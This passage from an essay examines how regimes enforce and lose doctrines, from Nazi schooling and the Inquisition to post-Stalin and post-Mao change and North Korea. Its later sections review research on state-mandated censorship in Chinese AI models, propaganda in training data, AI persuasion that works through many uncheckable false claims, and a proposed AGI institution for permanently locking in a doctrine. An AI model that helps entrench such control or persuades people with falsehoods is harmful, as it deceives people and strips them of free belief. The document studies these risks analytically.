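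That is strong evidence that a regime can create lasting conviction, and it took the Nazis only twelve years. Even so, extreme anti-Semites were a minority of the generation the Nazis taught. Indoctrination seems to work best on children and where it builds on their parents' prejudices. Its effects lasted as long as the people who had received it, but Germans born later, once the schools had stopped teaching Nazi doctrine, did not share those beliefs to the same degree.

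East Germany was under communist rule for about four decades. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002, using a large household survey that asked who should provide for people who were old, ill or out of work. East Germans were more likely to say the state, even after adjustment for income and other circumstances. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was closing, partly because older people were dying and partly because people were changing their minds. The paper estimated that the gap would take one to two generations, or roughly 20 to 40 years, to disappear almost completely.

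Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, dispute how much of this gap communism caused. The east had a larger working class and lower church attendance before the war. About a fifth of East Germany's population left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left probably liked communism less than those who stayed.

People can also want a generous state without accepting the whole official doctrine. East Germany's ruling party and its allies regularly claimed about 99% of the vote for their joint list, but in the free election of March 1990 the former ruling party, under a new name, won only about 16%. People seem to have dropped their public loyalty within months but kept some of their habits of mind for decades.

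Persecution can also leave damage that has little to do with belief in the doctrine. *The long-run effects of religious persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) draws on records of more than 67,000 trials held by the Spanish Inquisition between 1480 and 1820. Towns where the Inquisition was more active are poorer today, and their people are less educated and less trusting. The pattern remains after controlling for earlier wealth and religiosity, although some unmeasured difference between towns could still explain part of it. If the Inquisition caused this pattern, the distrust long outlasted the danger of being reported for heresy. The doctrine kept much less of its hold, since Spain has had full religious freedom since the 1970s and legalised same-sex marriage in 2005.

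### People who do not look

Censorship might work without convincing people or even frightening them very much. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months.

Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then spent a few months offering some of the students small rewards for correctly answering questions about foreign news, to encourage them to read it. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that the government had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. They passed a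 little of this knowledge on to their roommates.

So the students had sincerely held their earlier beliefs, but not deeply. Those beliefs changed quite easily once students read something else, but most had no particular wish to read it. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet, because few would look for political news and those who did would tell too few others. Cheap access to the truth therefore threatens an enforced doctrine less than one might hope. The result comes from students at elite universities during rapid economic growth, and people may look harder for news when they are hungry or at war.

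### The end of Catharism

In all of these cases the doctrine weakened after enforcement stopped, but persecutors sometimes succeed completely. MacAskill discusses the destruction of Catharism in *What We Owe the Future*. The Cathars were Christian dissenters in what is now southern France who believed that an evil power had made the material world. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them that lasted twenty years.

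MacAskill puts the number of dead at 200,000. This is at the low end of published estimates, which run from about 200,000 to a million and rest on very little evidence, since nobody counted at the time. Medieval figures are unreliable. The Pope's representative claimed that the crusaders killed nearly 20,000 people at Béziers in July 1209, which was probably more than the town's whole population. The local bishop had listed only about 220 suspected heretics there. Most of the crusade's dead were probably ordinary Catholics, so the total is little help in estimating how many Cathars had to be killed to end Catharism.

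Cathar preachers were still active when the crusade ended in 1229, and the Church needed another ninety years of investigation to get rid of them. In 1245 and 1246, two inquisitors at Toulouse questioned more than 5,000 people, asking each one whom they had seen with the heretics. Once neighbours had to inform on each other, it became dangerous even to greet a preacher. The inquisitors burned relatively few people. Bernard Gui, who worked in Toulouse in the early fourteenth century, sentenced more than 600 people, about 40 of them to death.

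This was enough because only someone who had received the faith's central rite and lived by its strict rules could give it to others, and believers thought the rite necessary for salvation. The inquisitors could therefore end the faith by catching a small number of preachers, and they burned the last one known in the region in 1321. A belief that anyone could learn from a book would have been much harder to destroy.

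Historians such as Mark Pegg and R. I. Moore doubt that an organised Cathar church existed before the persecution. They argue that inquisitors took scattered local customs and made them fit a heresy they had read about. Other historians defend the traditional account. If the sceptics are right, the Church destroyed something less coherent than a rival doctrine, and the case is weaker evidence that force can end a well-established belief. Either way, much of what historians know about the Cathars comes from the inquisitors' records. Mill's main hope for a suppressed truth was that later people would rediscover it, and a regime that also burned the records would have made that harder.

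### AI assistants that must follow a doctrine

Many people now get information from AI assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. A government that controls these assistants can reach people who would never read a party newspaper.

China has made this a legal duty. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. They also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how companies should test for this. Its forerunner, a technical document from 2024, shows how such a test works:

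- The company checks the model against 31 kinds of risk, and the first group consists of violations of core socialist values.
- It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. These include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes.

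The last requirement means that a company can't comply by building a model that avoids politics. The model has to give acceptable answers to questions about the political system. This is enforcement in the full sense, because the state decides the doctrine and can keep a service off the market if it doesn't comply.

The rules seem to affect what models say. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, both Chinese, refused about a third of them, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. They could have picked up this behaviour from censored Chinese websites rather than from deliberate instruction, but that is unlikely to explain all of it, because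 they also refused more often than the American models when the questions were in English.

State media can also influence models that the state does not regulate. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight et al., 2025) found large amounts of text from Chinese state media in public collections of training data. Commercial models had memorised distinctive propaganda phrases, and they described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers also took a model with public weights and trained it further on state propaganda, after which its answers became more favourable to the government. This experiment shows that propaganda can cause the change, whereas the difference between languages might only reflect what Chinese speakers think.

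This case involves both enforcement and accident. The Chinese state enforces its doctrine on its own press. Nobody required American companies to pass that doctrine on to their users. They did so only because they needed a lot of Chinese text, and state media publish a lot of it for free.

None of these measurements shows how the assistants affect their users' beliefs, but the Beijing students' behavior suggests that the effect could be large, since most of them relied on whatever information was easiest to get. People who ask an assistant for help with homework or a business plan will encounter its version of history without looking for it.

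### Convergence that nobody ordered

Some researchers worry that AI could narrow the range of people's beliefs even without a censor. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns its users' opinions, repeats them to other users in an authoritative tone, and then learns from users it has already influenced.

In their mathematical model, a group tries to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person makes fresh measurements of it and also listens to an AI adviser, which has no measurements of its own and only combines what people tell it. People treat the adviser's view as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, *λ*₁ the weight that the adviser gives to each person's confidence, and *λ*₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. Everything depends on whether

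*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

Below this point, the recycled confidence shrinks each time it goes around the loop, and the group finds the truth. Above it, this false confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever error its early measurements contained. With 100 people, this happens even if each side discounts the other's confidence by almost 90%.

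The condition looks very easy to meet with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger crowd. Real users also talk to each other, check facts and sometimes notice that the assistant is only repeating them. The proof shows that such a loop could lock in a false belief, but not that existing assistants have created such a loop.

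They also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about a controversial question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority knew only what the simulated people had told it. On all four topics tested, the population's beliefs ended up close to one extreme. But the simulated people never received new evidence, and a language model told to place high trust in an authority may defer to it more readily than a person would.

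The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations between roughly 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Variety did turn downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They also measured what people wrote about, and someone who starts using a chatbot for fewer kinds of task may still hold the same beliefs.

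A different loop could form between one person and a personal assistant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that learns its user's values from past conversations and, by acting on them, pulls the user back towards the person they used to be. Meanwhile the world changes, and the values that would serve the user best change with it. When the world changes at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up behind it by

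*v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)*

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. With the paper's default values (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the user is 40 time steps behind the world, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. If the pull rises to 0.5, the lag becomes 120 steps.

Tomašev and colleagues call the resulting danger a "trust trap". Users judge the assistant by how well it matches their own values. In the model, the gap between the assistant and its user depends only on how fast the world changes and how fast the assistant learns. With the default parameters, the assistant stays 10 steps behind its user, however far both have fallen behind the world. The user therefore gets no warning and keeps using the assistant. An assistant that flatters its user makes the gap look even smaller.

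The trap delays users rather than locking them in permanently. In one simulation, users with a strongly pulling assistant (*α* = 0.5) seem to be stuck after a sudden change in the world, but the run ends 120 steps later. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations imply that users would have closed more than half of the gap by then, and would close the rest if the run continued. Only a user who learned nothing from experience would stay trapped permanently. The model also assumes that there is a best set of values for each moment and that people gradually discover it, which is a large assumption when the doctrine concerns what is worth wanting.

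Neither loop involves a ruler, so both are examples of unplanned convergence, though a ruler could use them. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to assistants that also follow a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. In the extended model, those values pull different communities towards a single standard even if the communities never influence each other. Whether that counts as enforcement depends on whether people can choose another assistant.

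### How persuasive AI is

An assistant that states a doctrine may be less effective than one that argues for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

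The AI moved opinions further than every group of humans. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Many of them returned after practising against the AI and still lost. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

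The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, people tended to change their views more when a conversation contained more checkable claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were also very bad at telling which persuaders had told them more falsehoods. This would be useful to a regime, because its assistant could persuade people with false claims as long as it made many of them and its audience could not check them.

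But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation does not produce the kind of conviction that Voigtländer and Voth found in Germans half a century after the war. Nobody has yet tested whether years of daily conversation would, and those years would probably be more like a school curriculum than a fifteen-minute chat.

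The participants could also hear the other side whenever they liked. In an open society, rival campaigns could each use persuasive AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models are allowed to argue for. In China, the government has already taken over much of that decision.

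## How regimes that enforced a doctrine have ended

A regime that controls what its subjects believe can still fall, because its subjects are only one of the dangers it faces. Orwell, in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, gives a fuller list. The novel includes a long extract from a banned book, supposedly by the dissident Emmanuel Goldstein, about how the ruling Party stays in power. According to Goldstein, a ruling group can fall in only four ways:

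- A foreign power conquers it.
- It governs so badly that the masses revolt.
- It allows a strong and discontented middle group to form.
- It loses its self-confidence and its will to govern.

All four are usually present to some degree. A ruling class that could guard against all of them would stay in power permanently.

In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Goldstein thinks the Party has little to fear from conquest or popular revolt. The world's three superpowers are too strong to conquer each other, and people who have nothing to compare their lives with never notice that they are oppressed. He thinks the real dangers are ambitious people with too little to do and "the growth of liberalism and scepticism in their own ranks". So the Party watches its own members day and night and hardly cares what the poorest 85% of the population think. It also chooses new members by examination, because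 hereditary aristocracies have been short-lived while the Catholic Church, which recruits its leaders, has lasted for many centuries.

Orwell didn't believe that such a regime would last. In an essay on the political writer James Burnham, quoted by a reader on Econlib, he predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, because slavery was "no longer a stable basis for human society". The Soviet Union did perish, but whether a later regime could survive depends partly on why the Soviet Union fell.

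### War, succession and contact with foreigners

While working on his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2005) that the short lives of totalitarian regimes might be inherent or a lucky accident. If they were an accident, future rulers could study what went wrong and avoid it.

War ended Nazi Germany in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union and China survived their most brutal leaders and then became less repressive. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. Caplan thinks contact with richer and freer countries caused much of this change. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he argues that the new leaders heard how much richer and freer those countries were, which showed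 them that there were other ways to govern and gave them a reason to try one.

War looks like an easier ending to avoid than succession, because every human ruler dies. Hitler's doctrine required conquest, and the Khmer Rouge repeatedly attacked Vietnam, whose army drove them from power in January 1979. A regime whose doctrine didn't require expansion would be at less risk of ending this way, and having nuclear weapons would reduce the risk further.

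This leads to Caplan's dilemma. A regime needs each new leader to hold to the doctrine, but if it lets potential leaders travel, trade and read, some will lose their faith. If it cuts them off from foreign influence, they won't learn what its rivals have invented, and the regime will fall dangerously far behind. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

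The dilemma can take a very long time to hurt a regime. In 1614 the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, banned Christianity nationwide. They made families register with Buddhist temples, and in some places officials had people tread on Christian images every year. From 1635 Japanese people could not go abroad, and those who returned faced death. Japan fell behind in weapons, but this mattered little until American steamships arrived in 1853, because its rivals were far away and for most of that time had little interest in invading. The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new government stopped enforcing the ban in 1873, partly because Western governments objected. The shoguns were not totalitarian, since they left much of life alone, but they enforced the ban for about 250 years behind nearly closed borders.

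Caplan also offers an explanation for softening that doesn't depend on foreigners. In his *Book Club Commentary* on Orwell for Bet On It, he argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers who enjoy risk, but once a regime is stable, it attracts cautious opportunists who want a career. After two generations, he says, the opportunists vastly outnumber the believers, and some are too squeamish for mass murder. A reader suggested a related mechanism, in which a ruthless dictator eliminates anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so the survivors who compete to replace him are milder.

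If the selection argument is right, even a totalitarian world state might soften as its founders died. But if past regimes softened mainly because of contact with the outside world, a world state would lack that influence.

### How dictators lose office

Three or four famous regimes are too few to choose between these explanations, so it helps to look at dictatorships in general. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by non-constitutional means. There were 316 of them, including those who had held office for only a day. He could establish how 303 of them fell, and his categories can be roughly matched to Orwell's list:

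| Orwell's way of falling | Closest category in Svolik's data | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |
| Revolt | Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Revolt | Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| A discontented middle group | Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Loss of the will to govern | None | – | – |
| None | Assassination | 20 | 7% |

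Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. These insiders only loosely match Orwell's middle group, because most of them already belonged to the ruling class, while Goldstein means people just outside it. Loss of will has no matching category because it isn't a datable event. It could cause some of the exits in several other categories, as when a leader resigns rather than order his soldiers to shoot.

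These figures suggest that dictators have more to fear from their allies than from popular uprisings. Svolik argues that this is because no independent authority can make a dictator keep his promises. His allies can hold him to a bargain only by threatening to remove him, and they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed. A bold dictator can take a little more power each time they hesitate. If he succeeds several times, he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Such rulers usually lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule.

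The low count for uprisings does not necessarily contradict the economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that even an autocrat must give people what they want. Some dictators may have avoided an uprising by giving way to the threat of one, and they would not appear in these rows. In a separate critique of Mises, Caplan (2008) argues that the threat of revolution disciplines dictators much less than Mises claimed.

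The data also leave out the successions that matter most to Caplan. Svolik excludes natural deaths and constitutional changes of leader, so Stalin and Mao are missing. Many of the 303 leaders in the data were generals or strongmen who cared little about doctrine.

### The leader, the regime and the doctrine

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts regimes instead of leaders. It defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group its leaders come from and who has a say in choosing them. A regime ends when that group loses control. The data cover 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people.

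When an autocratic leader falls, a colleague may replace him, a different group may set up a new autocracy, or the country may become democratic. Geddes and her co-authors found that the regime fell with its leader in fewer than half of leadership changes, and that about half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy. Svolik counts the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as a coup, but the Communist Party governed for another 27 years.

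A leader's death threatens the regime even less. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and reported that the regime survived in roughly nine cases out of ten. This may be partly because a dictator who dies in office was never overthrown, so his regime was probably already secure. His colleagues have also usually had time to prepare for his death, and they all stand to lose if they fight each other in public.

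If regimes nearly always survive a leader's death, Caplan seems to have little reason to hope that succession will end them or to fear a ruler who never dies. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that abolishing ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only about four years.

If dictators could not die naturally, their average time in power might rise only modestly, even though the worst of them could rule far longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dictator has an 8% chance each year of losing power to other people and a 4% chance of dying naturally. He will rule for a little over eight years on average. If he could not die naturally, the average would rise to twelve and a half. The gain could be much larger for established autocrats like Stalin and Mao, who matter most here. Such a ruler might have only a 1% chance each year of losing power. With a 4%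 chance of dying naturally, he would rule for 20 years on average, and without it for 100.

The conflict between Caplan and the data mostly disappears once we separate the survival of a regime from the survival of its doctrine. Geddes and her colleagues count China in 1975 and China in 1985 as one regime because the same party chose the leaders. But between those years farmers moved from communes to their own plots, which was a large change for them.

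Caplan's account of totalitarianism explains how a regime can survive without its doctrine. In *The totalitarian threat*, he argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. A successor can therefore give up on changing human nature and stop most of the killing, but keep control of the police, the army and the newspapers. His regime may even become safer, since fewer people will have a reason to want him dead.

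### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. By the end of that month his successors had ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. A week later they announced that the "Doctors' Plot", in which mostly Jewish doctors had supposedly conspired to murder Soviet leaders, was a fabrication. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, was behind both decisions.

Beria and his colleagues had served Stalin for decades and had signed death warrants for him, but they had a strong personal reason to end the terror. Stalin had killed many people in their position and seemed to be preparing another purge. News of Western prosperity explains their decision less well. In Svolik's terms, an established autocrat had died and left allies who could still threaten each other. Beria's colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December, but he was the last top Soviet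 leader to die for losing a power struggle. After Vyacheslav Molotov and others failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, Khrushchev made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia, and Khrushchev himself received a pension when he lost power in 1964.

Stalin's heirs softened the enforcement much more than the doctrine. In 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to a closed session of the party congress, and later that year he sent tanks to crush a revolt in Hungary. He closed thousands of churches, and the party programme of 1961 promised that the country would have largely built communism by 1980. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the leaders could have chosen deep economic reform soon after Stalin's death. They kept central planning for more than thirty years. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev, the state again put writers on trial for their work.

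Caplan's explanation fits the next generation better. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, had visited Western Europe several times in the 1970s, and recalled in his memoirs wondering why Soviet people lived worse than people in other developed countries. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had studied at Columbia University and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. The party sent such men abroad because it needed people who understood its rivals. The Politburo chose Gorbachev but could not tell what he would do, which counts against the claim by Orwell's Goldstein that a group goes on ruling for as long as it can choose its successors.

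Gorbachev may not have lost his faith in the doctrine. The historian Stephen Kotkin argued in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that Gorbachev sincerely believed in a humane socialism and thought the system would work better if people could discuss its faults. On this account the doctrine helped to destroy the regime, because he believed its claims about popular support. By punishing critics for decades, the party had also deprived its leader of evidence about what people thought. Caplan partly agrees, writing in his commentary for Bet On It that Gorbachev didn't realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power.

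Caplan thinks that mass murder would have kept the Soviet regime in power. He wrote on Econlib (2010) that the leaders of Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power", and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have killed a few million people and stayed in charge. Some evidence for this comes from the New York Review of Books (1991), which compared the failed coup in Moscow that August with the Tiananmen Square massacre in Beijing two years earlier. In each city, eight hard-liners tried to save communist rule by force, and none of them appealed to communist doctrine. Deng sided with the hard-liners and had just enough authority to hold the army together. If Gorbachev had done the same, the system might conceivably have survived.

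But a leader who is willing to kill also needs people who will do the killing. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his forces to disperse protesters. Svolik recounts that the army stopped using force once the protests had spread across the country, and that the new authorities soon tried and shot Ceaușescu. His willingness to use violence doesn't fit the claim that regimes fall because they lose their nerve. That claim is also hard to test, because one can say of any fallen regime that a crueller ruler would have saved it. It is more useful if it also covers the officers' willingness to use force, since a dictator can't easily see their doubts.

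A falling oil price, a costly arms race and nationalist movements in the republics also weakened the Soviet state, making reform more attractive and repression harder to sustain. But communist parties in other poor countries kept their monopoly on power, so poverty alone did not force the Soviet party to give up its own.

### China after Mao

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Less than a month later Hua Guofeng, the successor he had chosen, arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, the radicals who had most wanted to continue the Cultural Revolution. Within a few years Deng had pushed Hua aside. Communes broke up, farmers began selling part of their harvest for their own profit, and foreign companies began to invest.

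Deng had lived in France as a young man, and in 1978 and early 1979 he visited other richer countries, including Japan, Singapore and the United States. Chinese officials who toured Western Europe in 1978 came home shocked at how far behind China was. This is close to what Caplan describes, but China also had problems at home that closed borders could not have hidden. According to *My father thinks Gorbachev is an idiot*, published in Russia in Global Affairs, the leadership in the late 1970s regularly received reports of malnutrition and near-starvation in the countryside. When Deng travelled to the United Nations in 1974, the government could find only 34,000 dollars in the treasury for the trip.

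Deng also had personal reasons. Mao had purged him twice, and Deng's eldest son was left paralysed after Red Guards persecuted him. Caplan suspects this broke Deng's youthful faith in revolution, and thinks China was very lucky not to get a second fanatic.

Luck may account for even more of what happened after Mao's death. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), the political scientist Joseph Torigian says that Chinese elite politics, from Mao's time through the 1980s, was about managing one's relationship with a suspicious top leader who kept changing his mind, not about competing policy platforms. He therefore rejects the common description of the struggle after Mao as a contest between reformers and conservatives. Hua had begun to open the economy before Deng took over. If Torigian is right, a softer doctrine didn't win by persuasion, and someone with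 other views but the same prestige in the army might have won instead.

The Chinese Communist Party dropped central planning and permanent class struggle but kept its claim to rule. In 1979 Deng announced four principles that nobody could question, including the party's leadership and Marxism-Leninism-Mao Zedong Thought. In 1981 the party officially ruled that Mao's achievements outweighed his mistakes. A chapter in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (2013) concludes that the party has kept its monopoly on power by fending off demands for political liberalisation. China gave up the most economically damaging part of its doctrine and became rich enough to compete with its rivals. It could then let millions of citizens study and travel abroad without losing control, so Caplan's dilemma has been much less severe for China than for the Soviet Union.

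The softening has also partly reversed. In 2012, Svolik cited China as a dictatorship where regular meetings and formal rules had made changes of leader predictable. In 2018 Xi Jinping removed the constitutional limit on his term as president, and he has now governed for longer than the old rules would have allowed. He also wrote his own "Thought" into the party's charter and tightened control over teaching and the press. In a Kellogg Institute podcast, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarianism. He may be exaggerating, since Chinese people have far more private freedom than they had under Mao, but the reversal still suggests that regimes don't reliably become milder as generations pass.

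Xi also seems to have learned from the Soviet collapse, as Caplan feared a later ruler might. According to a leaked account of a December 2012 speech, he told officials that the Soviet party had fallen because its ideals had wavered, and that in the end nobody had been man enough to resist. Caplan explains the collapse in almost the same way, but Xi treats the wavering as a mistake to avoid.

### North Korea

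North Korea is the hardest case for anyone who expects successors to soften a regime. Kim Il Sung led the state from its founding in 1948 until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong Un took over in his late twenties. Neither succession led to anything like the changes that followed Stalin's death in 1953 or the reforms that China began in 1978, and the regime has lasted longer than the Soviet Union did.

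North Korea's regime prepared for its first succession with unusual care. Kim Jong Il spent about two decades taking over the party and its propaganda before his father, Kim Il Sung, died. In 1974 he announced the Ten Principles, a code that demands absolute loyalty to Kim Il Sung and unconditional obedience to his instructions. Citizens have to memorise the code and use it to criticise themselves and each other at regular meetings. A 2013 revision added loyalty to Kim Jong Il and declared that the family's bloodline must carry on the revolution forever.

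Hereditary succession in North Korea makes it harder for a new leader to repudiate an earlier one. Khrushchev could denounce Stalin and still claim to be a good Leninist, but Kim Jong Un can't denounce his grandfather, Kim Il Sung, without attacking his own right to rule. Other officials can't easily claim to interpret the doctrine better than he does, because they aren't descended from Kim Il Sung. Kim Jong Un had his powerful uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in 2013, and South Korean and American officials believe that he ordered the murder of his half-brother at a Malaysian airport in 2017.

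Orwell's Goldstein thought hereditary rule was fragile. Caplan, in his commentary for Bet On It, says hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, because they never had to fight for it. That may be true on average, but a family that has made many enemies has good reason to fear what would happen if it did.

Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland in the 1990s and knew very well how people lived in a rich democracy, but he kept the North Korean system after he inherited power. A future party official who sees such a country may imagine living better under another system, but a future dictator already lives well and would lose everything if the system changed. Contact with foreigners probably does most to soften the views of mid-ranking officials, as Gorbachev was for years before he became the Soviet leader.

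North Korea is poor, as Caplan's dilemma predicts. The Bank of Korea estimates that its income per person is about a thirtieth of the South's, and in the 1990s, after Soviet aid ended, famine killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Yet the regime has stayed safe from its rivals because it spent its limited resources on weapons, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and borders China, which doesn't want it to collapse. A state can survive with just enough strength to deter an invasion, but it would need far more to impose its doctrine on other countries.

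Even so, much has changed. During the famine the state could no longer feed people, so they began to trade, and private markets became a normal part of life. In 2009 the government tried to suppress the traders by replacing the currency and wiping out most savings, but it partly backed down because people were so angry. Smugglers brought in South Korean dramas on discs and memory sticks. Surveys of refugees suggest that many North Koreans have watched them, though the refugees came mostly from provinces near the Chinese border and are not a random sample.

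The North Korean regime's response shows that a government can stop ordinary people from weakening its doctrine, at least for a time. A law of December 2020 allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films in large quantities. The government closed the border in January 2020 because of Covid-19 and then built more fences and guard posts along it. The number of refugees reaching South Korea fell from more than 2,900 in 2009 to 63 in 2021.

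North Korea's rulers have also changed the official doctrine themselves. They took Marxism-Leninism out of the constitution in 1992 and the word "communism" in 2009. For decades they taught that reunifying Korea was a sacred duty, but at the end of 2023 Kim Jong Un abandoned that goal and called the South a hostile state. Soon afterwards he had the reunification arch in Pyongyang demolished. Obedience to the Kims has proved very stable over three generations, but it leaves each Kim free to decide what his subjects must believe, so the family has entrenched its power much more firmly than any other value.

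### Old regimes and new tools

80,000 Hours concludes that no one has yet kept an oppressive regime unchanged for more than about a century. This is only limited reassurance, because the first regime usually described as totalitarian took power in 1917, so none could have lasted much longer than that. The North Korean regime and the communist parties of China, Vietnam and Laos remain in power. An estimate of how long such regimes last would be too low if it included only those that have ended.

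Every past regime had mortal rulers, depended on human soldiers and police, and had foreign countries nearby. Because no regime lacked any of these, historians also can't measure how much each one mattered or show what would happen without it. The softening in Moscow and Beijing came after a leader's death, for example, but historians can't say whether an immortal Stalin would have ruled for another fifty years or whether his frightened colleagues would eventually have killed him.

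Better surveillance is a partial exception, since some regimes had far more of it than others. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October that year, the security forces did not fire. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops, and local officials did not want to be responsible for a massacre. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

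New technology can also help people resist a regime. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord mentions the internet and encrypted messages as tools for rebellion. In North Korea, the advantage has shifted quickly between the state and its citizens. Memory sticks let people share forbidden films, so the state made phones and tablets that open only approved files and secretly take pictures of the screen. The police still need someone to look at the pictures, and that person may take a bribe or want to watch the film.

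## How AI could keep a doctrine from changing

Khrushchev, Deng and the younger Kims all changed an official doctrine while claiming to be faithful to its founder. They could do this because the founder was dead and his writings did not settle the questions they faced. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution, built from AGI systems, that would prevent later leaders from doing this. They include many safeguards because they want to show that someone could build it, and they think a real regime might need fewer.

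### A founder who can always answer

A regime would start by recording its doctrine. A written text keeps only a little of what its writers believed, and nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise. A mind could hold much more than a text. A regime might scan its founder's brain and run the copy on a computer, which researchers call whole-brain emulation, but Finnveden and his co-authors expect newly designed AGI to come sooner. The founders would spend a long time teaching such an AI what they meant, working through many awkward cases. They would also leave it a huge record of themselves, which it could use to predict what they would have said about cases they never discussed. It could learn almost any doctrine this way, from a ban on certain weapons to reverence for a particular religion.

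The regime then stores copies of this AI judge in many places. If an earthquake destroys one data centre, the regime replaces the lost copy with one from another centre. Only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could destroy every copy.

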